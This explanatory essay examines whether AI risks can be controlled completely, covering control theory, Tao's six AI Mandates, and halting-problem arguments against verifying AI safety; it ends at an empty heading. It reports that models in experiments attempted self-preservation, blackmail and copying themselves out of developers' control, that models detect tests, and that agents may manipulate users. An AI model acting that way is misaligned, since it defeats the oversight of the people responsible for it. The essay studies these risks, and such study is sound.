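# Can the risks of AI be controlled completely? The proposed control mechanisms and their limits

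## What controlling AI risk completely would mean

People try to control AI risk through measures meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm. Some measures are built into an AI system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a mechanism that halts the program. Others are social, such as product law and treaties between states. Yong Tao claims in a 2025 preprint that a small set of measures would give people complete control over the risks. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Both claims depend on what "risk", "control" and "complete" mean, and each word has more than one reasonable meaning.

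The systems in dispute are mostly general-purpose AI models, programs that can carry out many different tasks, such as writing text and computer code or operating a computer. Developers train such a model on large amounts of data, adjusting numerical weights inside it until its outputs improve. They do not write its behaviour as rules, so an engineer cannot look up the rule that went wrong, as they could in an ordinary program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that draws on more than 100 experts, notes that developers cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that training produces.

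### Risk and its sources

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A safeguard can reduce either one: good brakes make a crash less likely, and a seat belt makes the injury milder. Analysts often multiply the two, so a 10% chance of 100 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths both equal ten expected deaths. The product does not show whether a society could recover from the event, which matters a great deal for the most severe harms from AI.

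AI risk has four main sources. The first is misuse, where a system does what its user wants, but the user wants to commit fraud, break into computers or work towards a biological weapon. The second is accident, where a system fails at its task, for instance by inventing a fact or writing faulty code. The third is a system acting competently against its operators' intentions. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that fitted every training example but differed from the intended one. In the extreme case, called loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.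 The fourth source is social. AI may take over so much work that jobs and wages fall, or people may rely on it so much that they stop judging for themselves.

These sources call for different controls. A perfectly obedient system does not prevent misuse, because the harm starts with the person giving the orders. Obedience also does not prevent job loss, which can happen when thousands of systems all work as their buyers hoped. People can even lose control without any system resisting them, if they hand over so many important decisions that oversight becomes impractical. Anyone who claims to control "AI risk" therefore has to specify which harms they mean.

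AI agents have made the question practical. These systems pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a payment account. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguish them from earlier generative models because they act directly on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. Deployment rose sharply in 2025, and agents now write programs and act together on the web, where people know little about what they do. With the newest models, discoveries of real vulnerabilities in some critical software have risen by more than 1,000%. Models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy, and controlled experiments have elicited attempts at self-preservation, at blackmail and at copying the model out of its developer's hands. *Frontier AI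 Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists harms outside the laboratory to rights, physical safety and economic assets, using incident records of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development up to the end of August 2026. The evidence on loss of control is thinner. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies and arrived at "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and it rests on systems available up to mid-2025, which were already a generation behind the frontier when the review appeared.

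### Control

In engineering, control means regulating a running system so that it reaches a desired outcome despite disturbances. Casper and Mindermann add that this often works through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. *Limits to Control*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines control more generally: A controls B if A can influence B so as to achieve the part of B's state space that A desires. A state is a full description of a system at one moment (for a taxi, its position, its speed and what is near it), and the state space is the set of all its possible states. When the aim is to prevent harm, control then means being able to bring a system into the states one wants and keep it out of the others.

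Preventing harm does not require what control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, calls controllability. Controllability is the ability to move a system into any of its possible states, and a controller can keep a system out of harmful states without being able to steer it into them. Prevention does depend on observability, the ability to work out a system's internal state from its outputs, because a controller cannot correct a fault it cannot detect.

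Control also depends on acting early enough. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 50 kilometres per hour and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, that distance is about 12 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, no signal to the brakes can prevent the collision. The controller had to act earlier, by passing the parked cars more slowly, while it could still reach a safe state.

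### Four ways to obey an order

The "states one wants" depend on who wants them, and people seldom state explicitly what they want. Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a system gets from an order to an action. He uses the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger orders it to, even in the middle of a highway. It carries out the order even if the order is a mistake. Implicit control adds some common sense, so the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. The passenger can no longer choose the exact moment but is better protected from the traffic behind.

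Aligned control goes further, because the software uses a model of the passenger to guess the purpose of the order. If it guesses that the passenger probably wants a restroom, the car pulls in at the next rest stop. That is the most helpful response if the guess is right, but the worst if the passenger gave the order after smelling smoke. Uuk and colleagues call this kind "intention-based" control, to distinguish it from alignment in the wider sense. Delegated control needs no order. The car stops at a gym because the system's model predicts that a workout would do the passenger good. The passenger may end up healthier, but no longer decides where the car goes.

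Yampolskiy concludes that people have to trade safety against control. Humans in charge can give contradictory or malicious orders, but putting a machine in charge takes control away from them. The more room a system has to interpret an order, the less its developer can predict what it will do. This seems right for a single order, such as a passenger telling a car to stop, but most real control consists of the orders that follow. If the car heads for a rest stop but still obeys a second order, "no, here", the passenger regains most of the control lost to the loose interpretation. It is harder to say whether an advanced system would keep accepting that second order.

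The example also involves only one person. A passenger, a taxi company and a traffic authority may want different things from the same car, and Yampolskiy remarks that a developer who lets any user command a system no longer controls it. So a definition of control always has to include who is in control as well as what they control.

Control also differs from alignment. A system is aligned to its developers if it pursues the objectives they intend. According to Uuk and colleagues, robust alignment of this kind is sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong enough external safeguards might still contain a system with the wrong objectives. Some of the proposed mechanisms limit what a system can do, and others try to shape the objectives it pursues.

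### Three readings of "complete"

Complete control is control that holds for every relevant system, actor, situation and time. This definition sets the scope of control but not the standard it must meet. The strictest standard is zero harm, meaning the harm in question never happens. Another is a guaranteed property, meaning engineers show that one stated property holds for every input the system could receive. A third is a limit on residual risk, the risk that remains once all controls are in place.

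A fleet of driverless taxis could meet a residual-risk limit and still fail the standard of zero harm. Suppose a city allows at most one fatal crash per 200 million kilometres (the figures are invented). In one year the fleet drives 900 million kilometres and has three crashes that each kill one person, or one fatal crash per 300 million kilometres. That rate is well within the limit, but by the standard of zero harm, control has failed three times.

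Proving that an AI system has a certain safety property would not eliminate its risks, because people care about more than that property covers. Suppose engineers have proved that driving software never sends a taxi into a junction while its camera reports a red light. Even if the proof is flawless and covers every possible input, the taxi can still run a red light that a dirty camera reported as green, or hit a cyclist who crosses against the signal.

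The residual-risk limit also has a weakness, because someone has to check that it is being met. A fleet whose true crash rate was exactly at the city's limit would average 4.5 fatal crashes over 900 million kilometres, but by chance alone it would record three or fewer in about a third of years. One year with few crashes is therefore only modest evidence that a fleet meets the limit. For taxis, the remedy is to keep counting crashes over more kilometres.

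No such remedy exists for the gravest AI risks. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) writes that testers can at best tell a perfectly safe system from one that is as safe as an average person doing a similar task. He expects the public to reject machine errors even when they are rarer than human ones. That is a guess about attitudes, and it affects where a limit should lie, not whether a limit makes sense. He makes a stronger point about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. He argues that "safer AI" is the best that people can hope for against these risks, and that it is not enough. People can state a limit on the probability of extinction as easily as a limit on crashes, but they can't verify it by counting failures or correct the controls after the first one.

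### Every system, every actor, every time

Complete control of some AI systems is easy. Yampolskiy's own example is a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, which an engineer can verify line by line. The dispute is about the word "every". Let M be a set of control measures. M gives complete control of a harm if the following holds:

*For every system s, every actor a, every situation c and every time t, M keeps the harm within the chosen standard.*

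A single combination of s, a, c and t for which M fails makes the statement false. What counts as a failure depends on the standard. One crash refutes a claim of zero harm but not a claim about residual risk. A company that removes the safety software and runs its taxis far above the limit does refute the claim about residual risk. One of the definitions Yampolskiy collects is a "global" version of the control problem, which covers all advanced AI on the grounds that one escaped system would be enough to pose a threat.

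Complete control is harder to achieve when there are many systems. If 1,000 systems each have an independent 99.9% chance of staying under control for a year, the chance that all of them do is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Over ten years, that chance falls below 1 in 20,000.

Complete control can also fail for two kinds of reason, fundamental and practical. *Limits to Control* uses "fundamental limit" only for an absolute limit that follows from the physics of a system or from the way information travels in it. The 12 metres of braking distance are such a limit for a car at that speed on that road, whereas worn brake pads are a practical impediment that a mechanic can remove. The word "impossible" is used in both senses too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility, which always depends on stated axioms,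 from the admission "I can't see any way to do that." He thought the problem of building a safe AI was more likely to have a solution that nobody will find in time than to have no solution. The difference may not matter to the people who live with the result, but it matters for research, because effort and money can overcome only practical obstacles.

Anyone who says complete control is impossible in principle is also making a universal claim, that every set of measures M has an exception, including sets nobody has thought of yet. Yampolskiy repeats Yudkowsky's warning that one counterexample would refute this claim too. An optimist therefore has to produce one set of measures and show that it has no exceptions, while a pessimist has to show that every possible set has one. Finding an exception to Tao's measures would refute only Tao's measures. One reliably safe AI system wouldn't prove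 the optimists right either, since somebody else could still build a dangerous one.

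## The path from instruction to action, and where controls can be placed

Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, proposes six legal requirements, which he calls AI Mandates. He reasons that every action of an AI system results from a decision, and that every decision passes through the same steps. These steps, from a person's instruction to the system's action, make up the decision path. A legislator who knows them can require a control wherever something may go wrong.

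Tao has a Stanford doctorate in decision and risk analysis. His proposal, a preprint he last revised in December 2025, takes a theory that his mentor Ronald Howard developed for people and applies it to machines.

### Howard's decision analysis

Decision analysis is a method for making important choices under uncertainty. Howard, an engineer who taught at Stanford for decades, coined the term in the 1960s. In *Engineering Good Decisions*, a tribute written with three colleagues, Matheson (2026) recalls a seminar for General Electric executives where someone asked Howard whether his theory could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard replied "Of course" and spent the night wondering how. In *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, Howard and Matheson (1984) write that most of the effort in a real analysis goes into formulating the correct problem and interpreting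 the results, rather than into the calculations.

Howard defined a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of resources". Princeton's *What is a decision* dates the phrase to 1966 and credits it with separating plans from commitments. People can still change their minds after an "irrevocable" decision. In an example from the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, a customer can back out of a contract but may have to pay a cancellation fee. Under this definition, control is valuable just before the commitment. A taxi passenger who rejects a route before the car sets off loses nothing, but on a motorway she has to wait for the next exit.

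In the 1980s, when most researchers built AI systems on logic, several of Howard's students brought probability and decision theory into the field. Matheson adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, builds partly on Howard's doctoral work. But the workings of a system built with the help of decision theory may not divide into the steps a decision analyst would follow.

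### The steps of the path

The path begins when a person recognises that she needs a decision and hands part of it to a machine. In Tao's running example, Jane orders a driverless taxi across San Francisco, and the software makes hundreds of driving decisions for her. Tao calls this arrangement a human-AI decision hierarchy and insists that the person always stay on the upper level.

The next six steps match the six requirements for a good decision in *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016). Framing sets the scope, which for the taxi is choosing a route to Jane's destination, not deciding whether she should go there. Values are what the person wants, such as a quick and cheap ride. Alternatives are the things the system can do, here the routes it could take. Information is what the system can use to choose between them, including how likely each route is to be congested. Reasoning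 uses all of this to compare the alternatives, and the decision commits the system to one of them.

The system then needs resources to carry out the decision. These belong to Jane, whose fare pays for the ride and the electricity. She authorises their use in advance, because a taxi that needed her permission at every junction would be of little use to her. The last step is execution, which can be digital or physical. Software can approve a loan and transfer the money by itself, but it can move a car only if someone has connected the steering and motor to digital controls. Tao regards this dependence as a permanent advantage for people, and his physical safeguards depend on it.

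Tao says that AI developers try to follow this process, with some variations. The process describes a route planner fairly well, because an engineer can point to the list of routes and the formula that scores them. It fits a general-purpose model much less well, because the learned weights need not contain a list of alternatives or a statement of the user's values that an inspector could read. Tao concedes that a text-generating model has far too many possible outputs to check in advance, so he would check the draft answer instead. For these models, the path shows where developers could attach controls around the model, but not where a decision forms inside it.

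### The best permitted action

Tao treats a decision as a constrained optimisation, a search for the best option among those that satisfy certain conditions. He takes the idea from *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, a textbook by Howard and Ali Abbas. The user's values determine which option is best, and ethics, laws and regulations determine which options the system may consider. Let A be the set of available actions, L the set of actions that the rules permit, and u(o) the value of an outcome o to the user. The system should choose

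*the action a, in both A and L, for which E[u | a] = Σ p(o | a) · u(o) is highest.*

Here p(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Suppose Jane has to catch a train. Arriving on time is worth $40 to her, and arriving late is worth nothing. The taxi can take three routes, one of which uses a street reserved for buses. All the numbers are invented.

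| Route | Chance of arriving on time | Fare | Expected value to Jane | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 70% | $12 | 0.70 × $40 − $12 = $16.00 | Yes |
| Ring road | 95% | $15 | 0.95 × $40 − $15 = $23.00 | Yes |
| Bus street | 99% | $10 | 0.99 × $40 − $10 = $29.60 | No |

The constraint makes the taxi take the ring road instead of the bus street, which the software would otherwise choose. Jane gives up $6.60 of expected value, and the people on the bus street keep the rule's protection.

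Such a constraint is stricter than a fine. If the software treated the bus street as carrying a 10% chance of a $50 fine, the expected fine would be $5, and the bus street would still rank first, at $24.60. Tao therefore keeps the user's values separate from everyone else's. He thinks merging the conflicting values of eight billion people into a single formula is nearly impossible, so he uses existing rules to represent the values of everyone except the user.

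The formula depends on u representing Jane's values, but the software maximises whatever its developers specified or its training produced. The game-playing agent that went to the coin's old location was optimising well, but for the wrong value. A rule constraint would not have corrected it, because walking to an empty corner breaks no rule.

The formula also ignores legal harm. If the ring road takes Jane past a school at the end of the school day, the extra danger to the children counts only if she cares about it or a law forbids the route. *An Assessment of Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1980) describes the method as a way to represent the decision-maker's own information and preferences. Tao says people maximise their own values while making sure the rest of society is no worse off, but obeying the law does not ensure that.

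### The six mandates and five pillars

Tao wants countries to turn the mandates into law. He suggests that the mandates could fill gaps in the European Union's AI Act, which he wrongly dates to November 2023 (the EU adopted it in 2024). The first three mandates belong inside AI systems, and the other three are rules for society that keep the first three effective.

| Mandate | Requirement | Where it acts |
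|---|---|---|
| AIM 1 | The system's decisions and actions stay within existing ethics, laws and regulations. | Alternatives, or the final decision |
| AIM 2 | People can override a physical system that could kill or do material damage. | Alternatives and the final decision, including during execution |
| AIM 3 | The system uses resources only with the user's authorisation. | Between decision and execution |
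| AIM 4 | AI systems have a class of identity distinct from that of humans. | Outside the path, as a basis for AIM 5 and AIM 6 |
| AIM 5 | AI systems own no resources. | Outside the path, so that the system still needs the user's authorisation |
| AIM 6 | AI systems do not vote or hold official office. | Outside the path, so that they cannot direct an organisation's resources |

Tao groups his proposals under five pillars. Pillar I is alignment with the user's preferences. It has no mandate because he thinks customers already reward developers for it. Pillar II is compliance with society's rules (AIM 1), and Pillar III is human control (AIM 2 and AIM 3). Pillar IV limits the rights of AI systems in society (AIM 4 to AIM 6). Pillar V covers spillover harms from AI use, above all job loss, and also has no mandate.

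Tao prefers controls inside AI systems because they act close to the cause of a harm, and he says that only such controls can prevent existential threats. *Normative active inference* (2025) partly supports this preference. It distinguishes governing the companies that build AI from governing the behaviour of AI agents, and recommends built-in mechanisms for the agents. But it recommends them in addition to rules for companies, which is a weaker claim than Tao's.

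None of the six mandates directly governs framing, information or reasoning. Without a mandate for information, AIM 1 is weaker, because the system can compare a rule only with the situation its data describe. If the taxi's map wrongly shows the bus street as open to all traffic, the software will find the route legal and take it. Jane may notice such a mistake and use the override, but the system is then relying on her to do what the constraint was meant to do. The lack of a mandate for framing is surprising because the theory descends from Howard's, and he and Matheson assigned much of an analyst's effort to formulating the problem.

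Tao also writes separate versions of the mandates for generative models, reasoning that these mainly produce words and pictures for people to act on. For example, the generative version of AIM 2 applies when a model suggests an action that could kill or do material damage. AI agents fit awkwardly into this division, because an agent that deletes a company's records is neither advising a person nor driving a motor. Tao counts digital decisions as physical if they lead to physical effects within a few steps, as in banking or healthcare. This covers some agents but leaves the boundary unclear. A legislator would have to write an override rule for agents whose actions do all their damage on computers.

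### Governing decisions or capabilities

Tao's proposal differs most from others in its claim that governments can govern the decisions of AI systems but not their capabilities. A capability is something a system can do, such as finding a flaw in a program. A decision is how the system uses that capability in a given case, such as reporting the flaw or exploiting it. Tao argues that capabilities emerge from training, that nobody can observe them directly, and that the same capability can serve good or bad ends. He compares them to human thoughts, which the law does not restrict, even for prisoners. He says that attempts to govern capabilities affect only the pace of development, and that calls for a moratorium have done little except raise awareness.

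*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), the first work in Tao's list of references, takes the opposite view. It recommends that governments prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it in response to "worrying capabilities" until adequate protections exist. It also recommends that companies state in advance which safety measures they will take if they find specified dangerous capabilities. Such a policy requires a test for the capability and a reason to think that existing safeguards could not handle it, but no judgment about whether the capability is good or bad.

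These tests are imperfect, since models can often recognise them. But Tao's own method for checking AIM 1 has the same problem, because it also relies on testing systems in large numbers of scenarios. His comparison with thoughts has another weakness, which is that nobody can copy a burglar's skills out of his head, while a thief who copies a model's weights obtains its capabilities and may be able to remove its developer's controls.

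Harm can also occur before any user delegates a decision. Developers train and test AI agents by letting them act, and an agent with network access can damage other people's systems during a test. The experiments in which models tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control were also tests. Tao says a model begins to make independent decisions once its developer releases it. He could close this gap by treating every training run and test as a decision that a developer delegates, and applying the mandates from the first run. That would be sensible, but it would regulate development, the stage at which capabilities arise.

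The framework already includes what a government would need to regulate capabilities. Training a more capable model is a human decision that requires chips, electricity and staff, and Tao himself names compute and electricity among the few limits on the speed of AI progress. A government that can regulate that decision can influence which capabilities are developed. Developers can also influence capabilities through design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions the option of avoiding independent, general-purpose agency altogether and building AI purely for "epistemic functions", meaning to help people know things.

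Limits on capability could even operate while a system runs. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes to slow selected AI workloads by restricting their use of memory resources on the chip. This would be a partial form of capability control, because slowing a model does not remove anything it has learned. Tao is right that one cannot tell from a list of capabilities what a system will do in a particular case, which is a reason to govern its decisions in addition to limiting its capabilities.

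### Who originates a decision

According to Tao, every decision begins with a person. He writes that today's AI systems cannot identify the need for a new decision on their own, although they may be able to break a goal into subgoals. He acknowledges that this premise may need to be reconsidered for more advanced systems. AI agents already give reason to question it, because their subgoals can be important decisions.

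*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives "make as much money as possible" as an example of an open-ended goal that requires a lot of interaction with the real world, and says that AI systems should refuse such instructions until research has shown that they can follow them safely. Suppose a user gives an agent this instruction and access to a payment account. The agent has to choose a line of business, find customers, and decide whether to borrow money or hire people. These decisions are still formally the user's because she started the process, but she framed none of them and may not know that they exist.

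Jane's taxi also makes hundreds of decisions from one instruction, but her destination and the traffic laws narrowly limit them. Human origin therefore provides control only to the extent that the instruction settles what the agent does. A law could require agents to check with the user before they pursue a new kind of subgoal, and AIM 3 would partly do this for decisions that spend the user's money. Someone would still have to define "a new kind of subgoal" in a way that software can apply.

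A system may also influence the instruction itself. *Normative active inference* lists the manipulation of users' beliefs among the risks of agents that plan far ahead. If an agent persuades its user that a risky investment is safe and she then orders it to invest, the decision only nominally starts with her. Tao acknowledges that advanced AI could persuade people to act for it, and proposes user education and severe penalties for those who help it get around the controls. Penalties may deter people who knowingly help the AI, but they are unlikely to deter a user who believes the idea was her own.

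### The same structure at every level of intelligence

Tao argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would excel in all intellectual work, would make better decisions than current systems but follow the same decision structure. He concludes that his framework's mandates could govern current AI, AGI and even artificial superintelligence, which would far surpass people.

A control can lose its effect even if the structure stays the same. A stronger system may find more alternatives, including some that the people who wrote the rules did not think of. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one alternative in 10,000 is harmful but allowed by the rules, independently of the others. A system that considers three alternatives has a 0.03% chance of finding at least one such option. If it considers 10,000, the chance is about 63%. The formula selects the permitted option that scores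 highest for the user, so the system will choose a harmful option if it ranks first.

Overrides have a similar problem, since their users must understand what a system is doing in time to stop it. Tao replies that AIM 1 to AIM 3 work regardless of a system's intelligence, because their core safeguards can be physical devices that software cannot operate. Yet he also writes that more advanced AI needs stronger brakes, and that AGI might use persuasion or robots to reach those devices. His position is best read as a claim that the places to put controls stay the same, while the controls have to improve. This version is more plausible, but it does not show that people can strengthen the controls as fast as the systems improve.

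### Thresholds and the people outside the market

People don't want a human to approve every turn of a steering wheel, so AIM 2 and AIM 3 apply fully only above some threshold of possible harm. Tao suggests that market forces can set these thresholds, perhaps with recognition from a public authority. He cites the "Pull Aside" button in Waymo's driverless taxis as evidence. He argues that a passenger who felt unsafe with it would probably not ride again, so the many rides people take indicate that at least some of them accept the design.

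Those rides show what passengers accept, but pedestrians and other drivers share the danger without buying a ride. Tao himself says that self-driving cars have fewer accidents overall than human-driven cars but twice as many rear-end collisions. If he is right, part of the harm falls on the people in the car behind, who have no say through the market.

An example with invented figures shows how the market can go wrong. Suppose a better emergency stop slows each trip slightly, which costs the passenger $1.00 in lost time. It prevents expected harm worth $0.40 to the passenger and $0.90 to people outside the taxi. The passenger prefers a taxi without it, because she would lose $1.00 to gain $0.40. The device prevents $1.30 of harm in total at a cost of $1.00, but a company that installs it could still lose customers to one that doesn't.

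Howard would have objected to leaving this choice to customers. In a 1980 essay, reprinted in his collection with Matheson, he asks how much a person would have to be paid to swallow a pill with a small, known chance of killing her painlessly, such as 1 in 10,000. Her answer shows how she values a small risk of death, and she can use it to decide consistently which risks to accept and which to pay to avoid. But Howard adds that only the person at risk, or an agent she has chosen, may ethically use this method on her behalf. He holds that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without that person's consent.

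He also suggests enforcing it by having society set a maximum for the expected loss that one person may impose on another through a risk of death. A court could forbid any risk above that maximum unless the person creating it showed that he had insurance to pay the damages if someone died. A taxi company could not meet this rule merely by showing that its passengers were content. Tao similarly writes that market forces and ethics reduce risk less well when reducing it does not benefit developers and their customers.

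Competition may weaken the thresholds over time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that parties may seek an advantage by interrupting their AI systems less often and spending less on automated supervision. The warning concerns international rules for advanced models, but a company whose rivals offer faster service has the same incentive.

Other proposals base thresholds on how dangerous the action is. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) would let AI act alone on low-risk tasks such as data entry, require human supervision for moderate-risk tasks such as content moderation, and leave the final decision to people when AI controls surgical robots or weapons. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) requires a human review before the system carries out high-risk actions, and approval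 from more than one qualified person for actions above a risk threshold.

These schemes protect bystanders better in principle, because a customer's tolerance does not decide an action's category. They suit a loan or a planned operation, but not an emergency stop, which leaves no time for even one approval. For a driverless taxi, a public authority would have to set the threshold before the journey and count the risk to everyone on the road. Tao's proposal leaves room for such an authority but gives it the task of recognising the market's choice, although its main use would be to overrule that choice.

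### From complete control to residual human error

The title of Tao's preprint promises to control AI risks "completely". The abstract says the mandates can rein in the dangers "as completely as humanly possible" and substantially reduce the risks to "residual human errors". The conclusion says only that the brake system "potentially" reduces them this far. Tao also calls the six mandates illustrative, not exhaustive, and suggests that addiction to AI might deserve another one.

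He does not define complete control as zero harm. Early in the preprint, he explains that instead of eliminating a risk, societies more often reduce it to a level that is acceptable given the cost of reducing it further. To meet this residual-risk standard, he would have to say how much risk is acceptable and estimate how much would remain with the mandates in place, but he does not do either.

Whether the remainder is "human error" also depends on how broadly the term is defined. Tao applies it to people whom an AI system has persuaded to act on its behalf. If it also covers developers who build a control badly or leave it out, the claim excludes very little, because people build all AI systems and almost any failure would count as human error. If it covers only mistakes by users, the claim is false, because a system with a flawed constraint can cause harm even when its user makes no mistakes.

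Job loss fits neither meaning of the description. Tao thinks AI could conceivably replace 30 to 65% of agricultural, manufacturing and service jobs within a few decades, but he gives no calculation for this range. He notes that farming once employed nearly all Americans and now employs 1 to 2%, while new industries took in the rest. He warns that AI may displace people faster than farm machinery did and create fewer new jobs, though he expects some new work in testing and monitoring AI systems.

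His main suggestion is to make lifelong learning a fallback job, supported by a basic income and open to anyone who loses paid work. Contributions from AI developers might help fund it. He presents this as a thought experiment, leaves open how a government would pay for it, and proposes no mandate under Pillar V.

He has good reason to look outside AI systems for an answer. Suppose a haulage company replaces 500 drivers with software that obeys every traffic law, accepts every override and spends only what its owner authorises. The drivers are out of work even though all six mandates hold, the company gets what it wanted, and nobody has made an error.

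## Proofs of safety and proofs that control is impossible

The earliest a control can act is before the system runs. An engineer states a property that every program must have, a checker examines each program for it, and only those that pass may run.

A proof can cover more than any amount of testing. Suppose a taxi's software sends every speed request through this line:

```
speed = min(requested, 50)
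```

The smaller of two numbers is never larger than either one, so the speed never exceeds 50, whatever the rest of the software requests. Testers could try a million requests and miss the one that fails, but this proof covers every request. Engineers call this kind of proof formal verification and already use it in safety-critical systems such as train scheduling. The best-known argument that they cannot do the same for advanced AI starts from a result Alan Turing proved in 1936.

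### The halting problem

A program that counts up from 1 and stops at 100 will finish, while one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number will run forever. Often nobody can tell whether a program will finish. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unsettled since the 18th century, is that no such number exists, so nobody knows whether this short program will ever open the safe.

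The halting problem asks for a single program that settles all such cases. It would take the text of any program and an input, and answer whether that program eventually stops. Turing showed that it cannot exist. Suppose somebody had written it and called it `halts`. A programmer could then write:

```
contrary(P):
    if halts(P, P): loop forever
    else: stop
```

The program `contrary` takes the text of a program P, uses `halts` to check whether P would stop if given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` is run on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop. The prediction is wrong either way, so no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

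Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer it correctly for every input. A cleverer checker would not help, because the argument assumes nothing about the checker except that it is a program. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that this applies to superintelligent checkers too. They would be physical devices, and as far as physicists know, no physical device can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory cannot.

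### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the halting problem to argue that people cannot contain an AI system far more intelligent than themselves. A journal version followed in 2021. They start from a generous assumption, that people have managed to state precisely what counts as harm. Let `Harm(R, D)` be a checker that reports whether program R, given input D, will harm humans. Their argument then takes only a few lines:

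```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    HarmHumans()

halts(T, I):
    return Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I))
```

`HaltHarm` runs an arbitrary program T in isolation, where T cannot affect anyone, and then does something harmful if and only if T stops. A correct verdict on `HaltHarm` would therefore show whether T stops, and the last two lines would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, no perfect harm-checker exists.

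This proof is sound, but it concerns all programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues need a further step to apply it to superintelligence. They assume that a superintelligent system must be able to run any program and that it can harm humans, and they conclude that containing it is incomputable. But being able to run any program does not make a system harmful or make it impossible to predict whether it will cause harm. Software that runs any program in isolation and then discards the result can perform every computation, yet it never harms anyone. Such software is useless, and a useful system has to act on some of its results. Still, to prove that nobody can check a particular system, one has to show that its harmful actions depend on arbitrary computations, not just that it could perform them.

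The theorem also concerns prediction, and people can sometimes prevent what they cannot predict. Blocking the call to `HarmHumans()` when the program makes it is enough to make `HaltHarm` safe, even if nobody knows whether T stops. This works well if the harmful step is easy to recognise, such as a command to open a valve.

Filtering works less well if the harmful step is itself a program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) studies AI agents that write programs and ask a computer to run them. It counts a program as dangerous if it behaves exactly like a dangerous program, known or unknown. Every program can be rewritten in infinitely many ways without changing its behaviour, so a blacklist of program texts always misses some dangerous versions. No filter can recognise all of them by their behaviour either.

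Franco and Gershenson also point out that one step of a language model is a bounded calculation that always finishes. Prediction becomes difficult when software connects the model to a computer in a loop. They describe an agent that has the computer run a harmless program p and, if p finishes, a dangerous program q. The agent is simple, but it is dangerous exactly when p stops, so predicting what it will do can be as hard as the halting problem. Filters against dangerous tools have to account for this loop even when the model itself does not change.

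### Rice's theorem and Fox's objection

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result. He proved that if a property depends only on the answers a program gives to its inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, no single program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could decide whether a program ever prints the word "fire". Given any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I without printing anything and then prints "fire". The new program prints the word exactly when T stops on I, so the checker would again solve the halting problem. To prove the same for another property, we replace the final step with a program that differs in that property from one that never answers.

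Fox set out to extend the method of Alfonseca and colleagues to the traits people want from AI, such as being intelligent, contained or moral, but concluded that Rice's theorem may not make them undecidable. Each trait describes some machines and not others, as the theorem requires. However, the theorem covers only what a program answers, not how it arrives at the answer, and Fox thinks these traits depend on both.

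Rice's theorem covers only properties that are determined by a program's output, and some safety properties also depend on how the program runs. Acting morally can depend on speed. An autonomous bus that needs an hour to decide how to avoid a cyclist is not acting morally, however good its eventual answer. Containment can depend on the use of memory. A program could write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give the same harmless output as a program that never touched the secret. Anyone able to read the memory would learn the secret only from the first program. If containment includes keeping such secrets, two programs with identical output can differ in whether they are contained, so Rice's theorem does not apply.

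Fox concludes that whether these traits are decidable remains an open question. This corrects the use of Rice's theorem but does not prove that checkers can work, and Fox expects containment to turn out undecidable anyway. It also does not affect the `HaltHarm` argument for harm as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. Adding requirements about speed or memory rarely makes an undecidable question easier. The distinction is also useful because some facts about how a program works, such as whether it contains a network command, are easy to check by reading it, and engineers can design programs so that safety follows from such facts.

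### What a checker can still do

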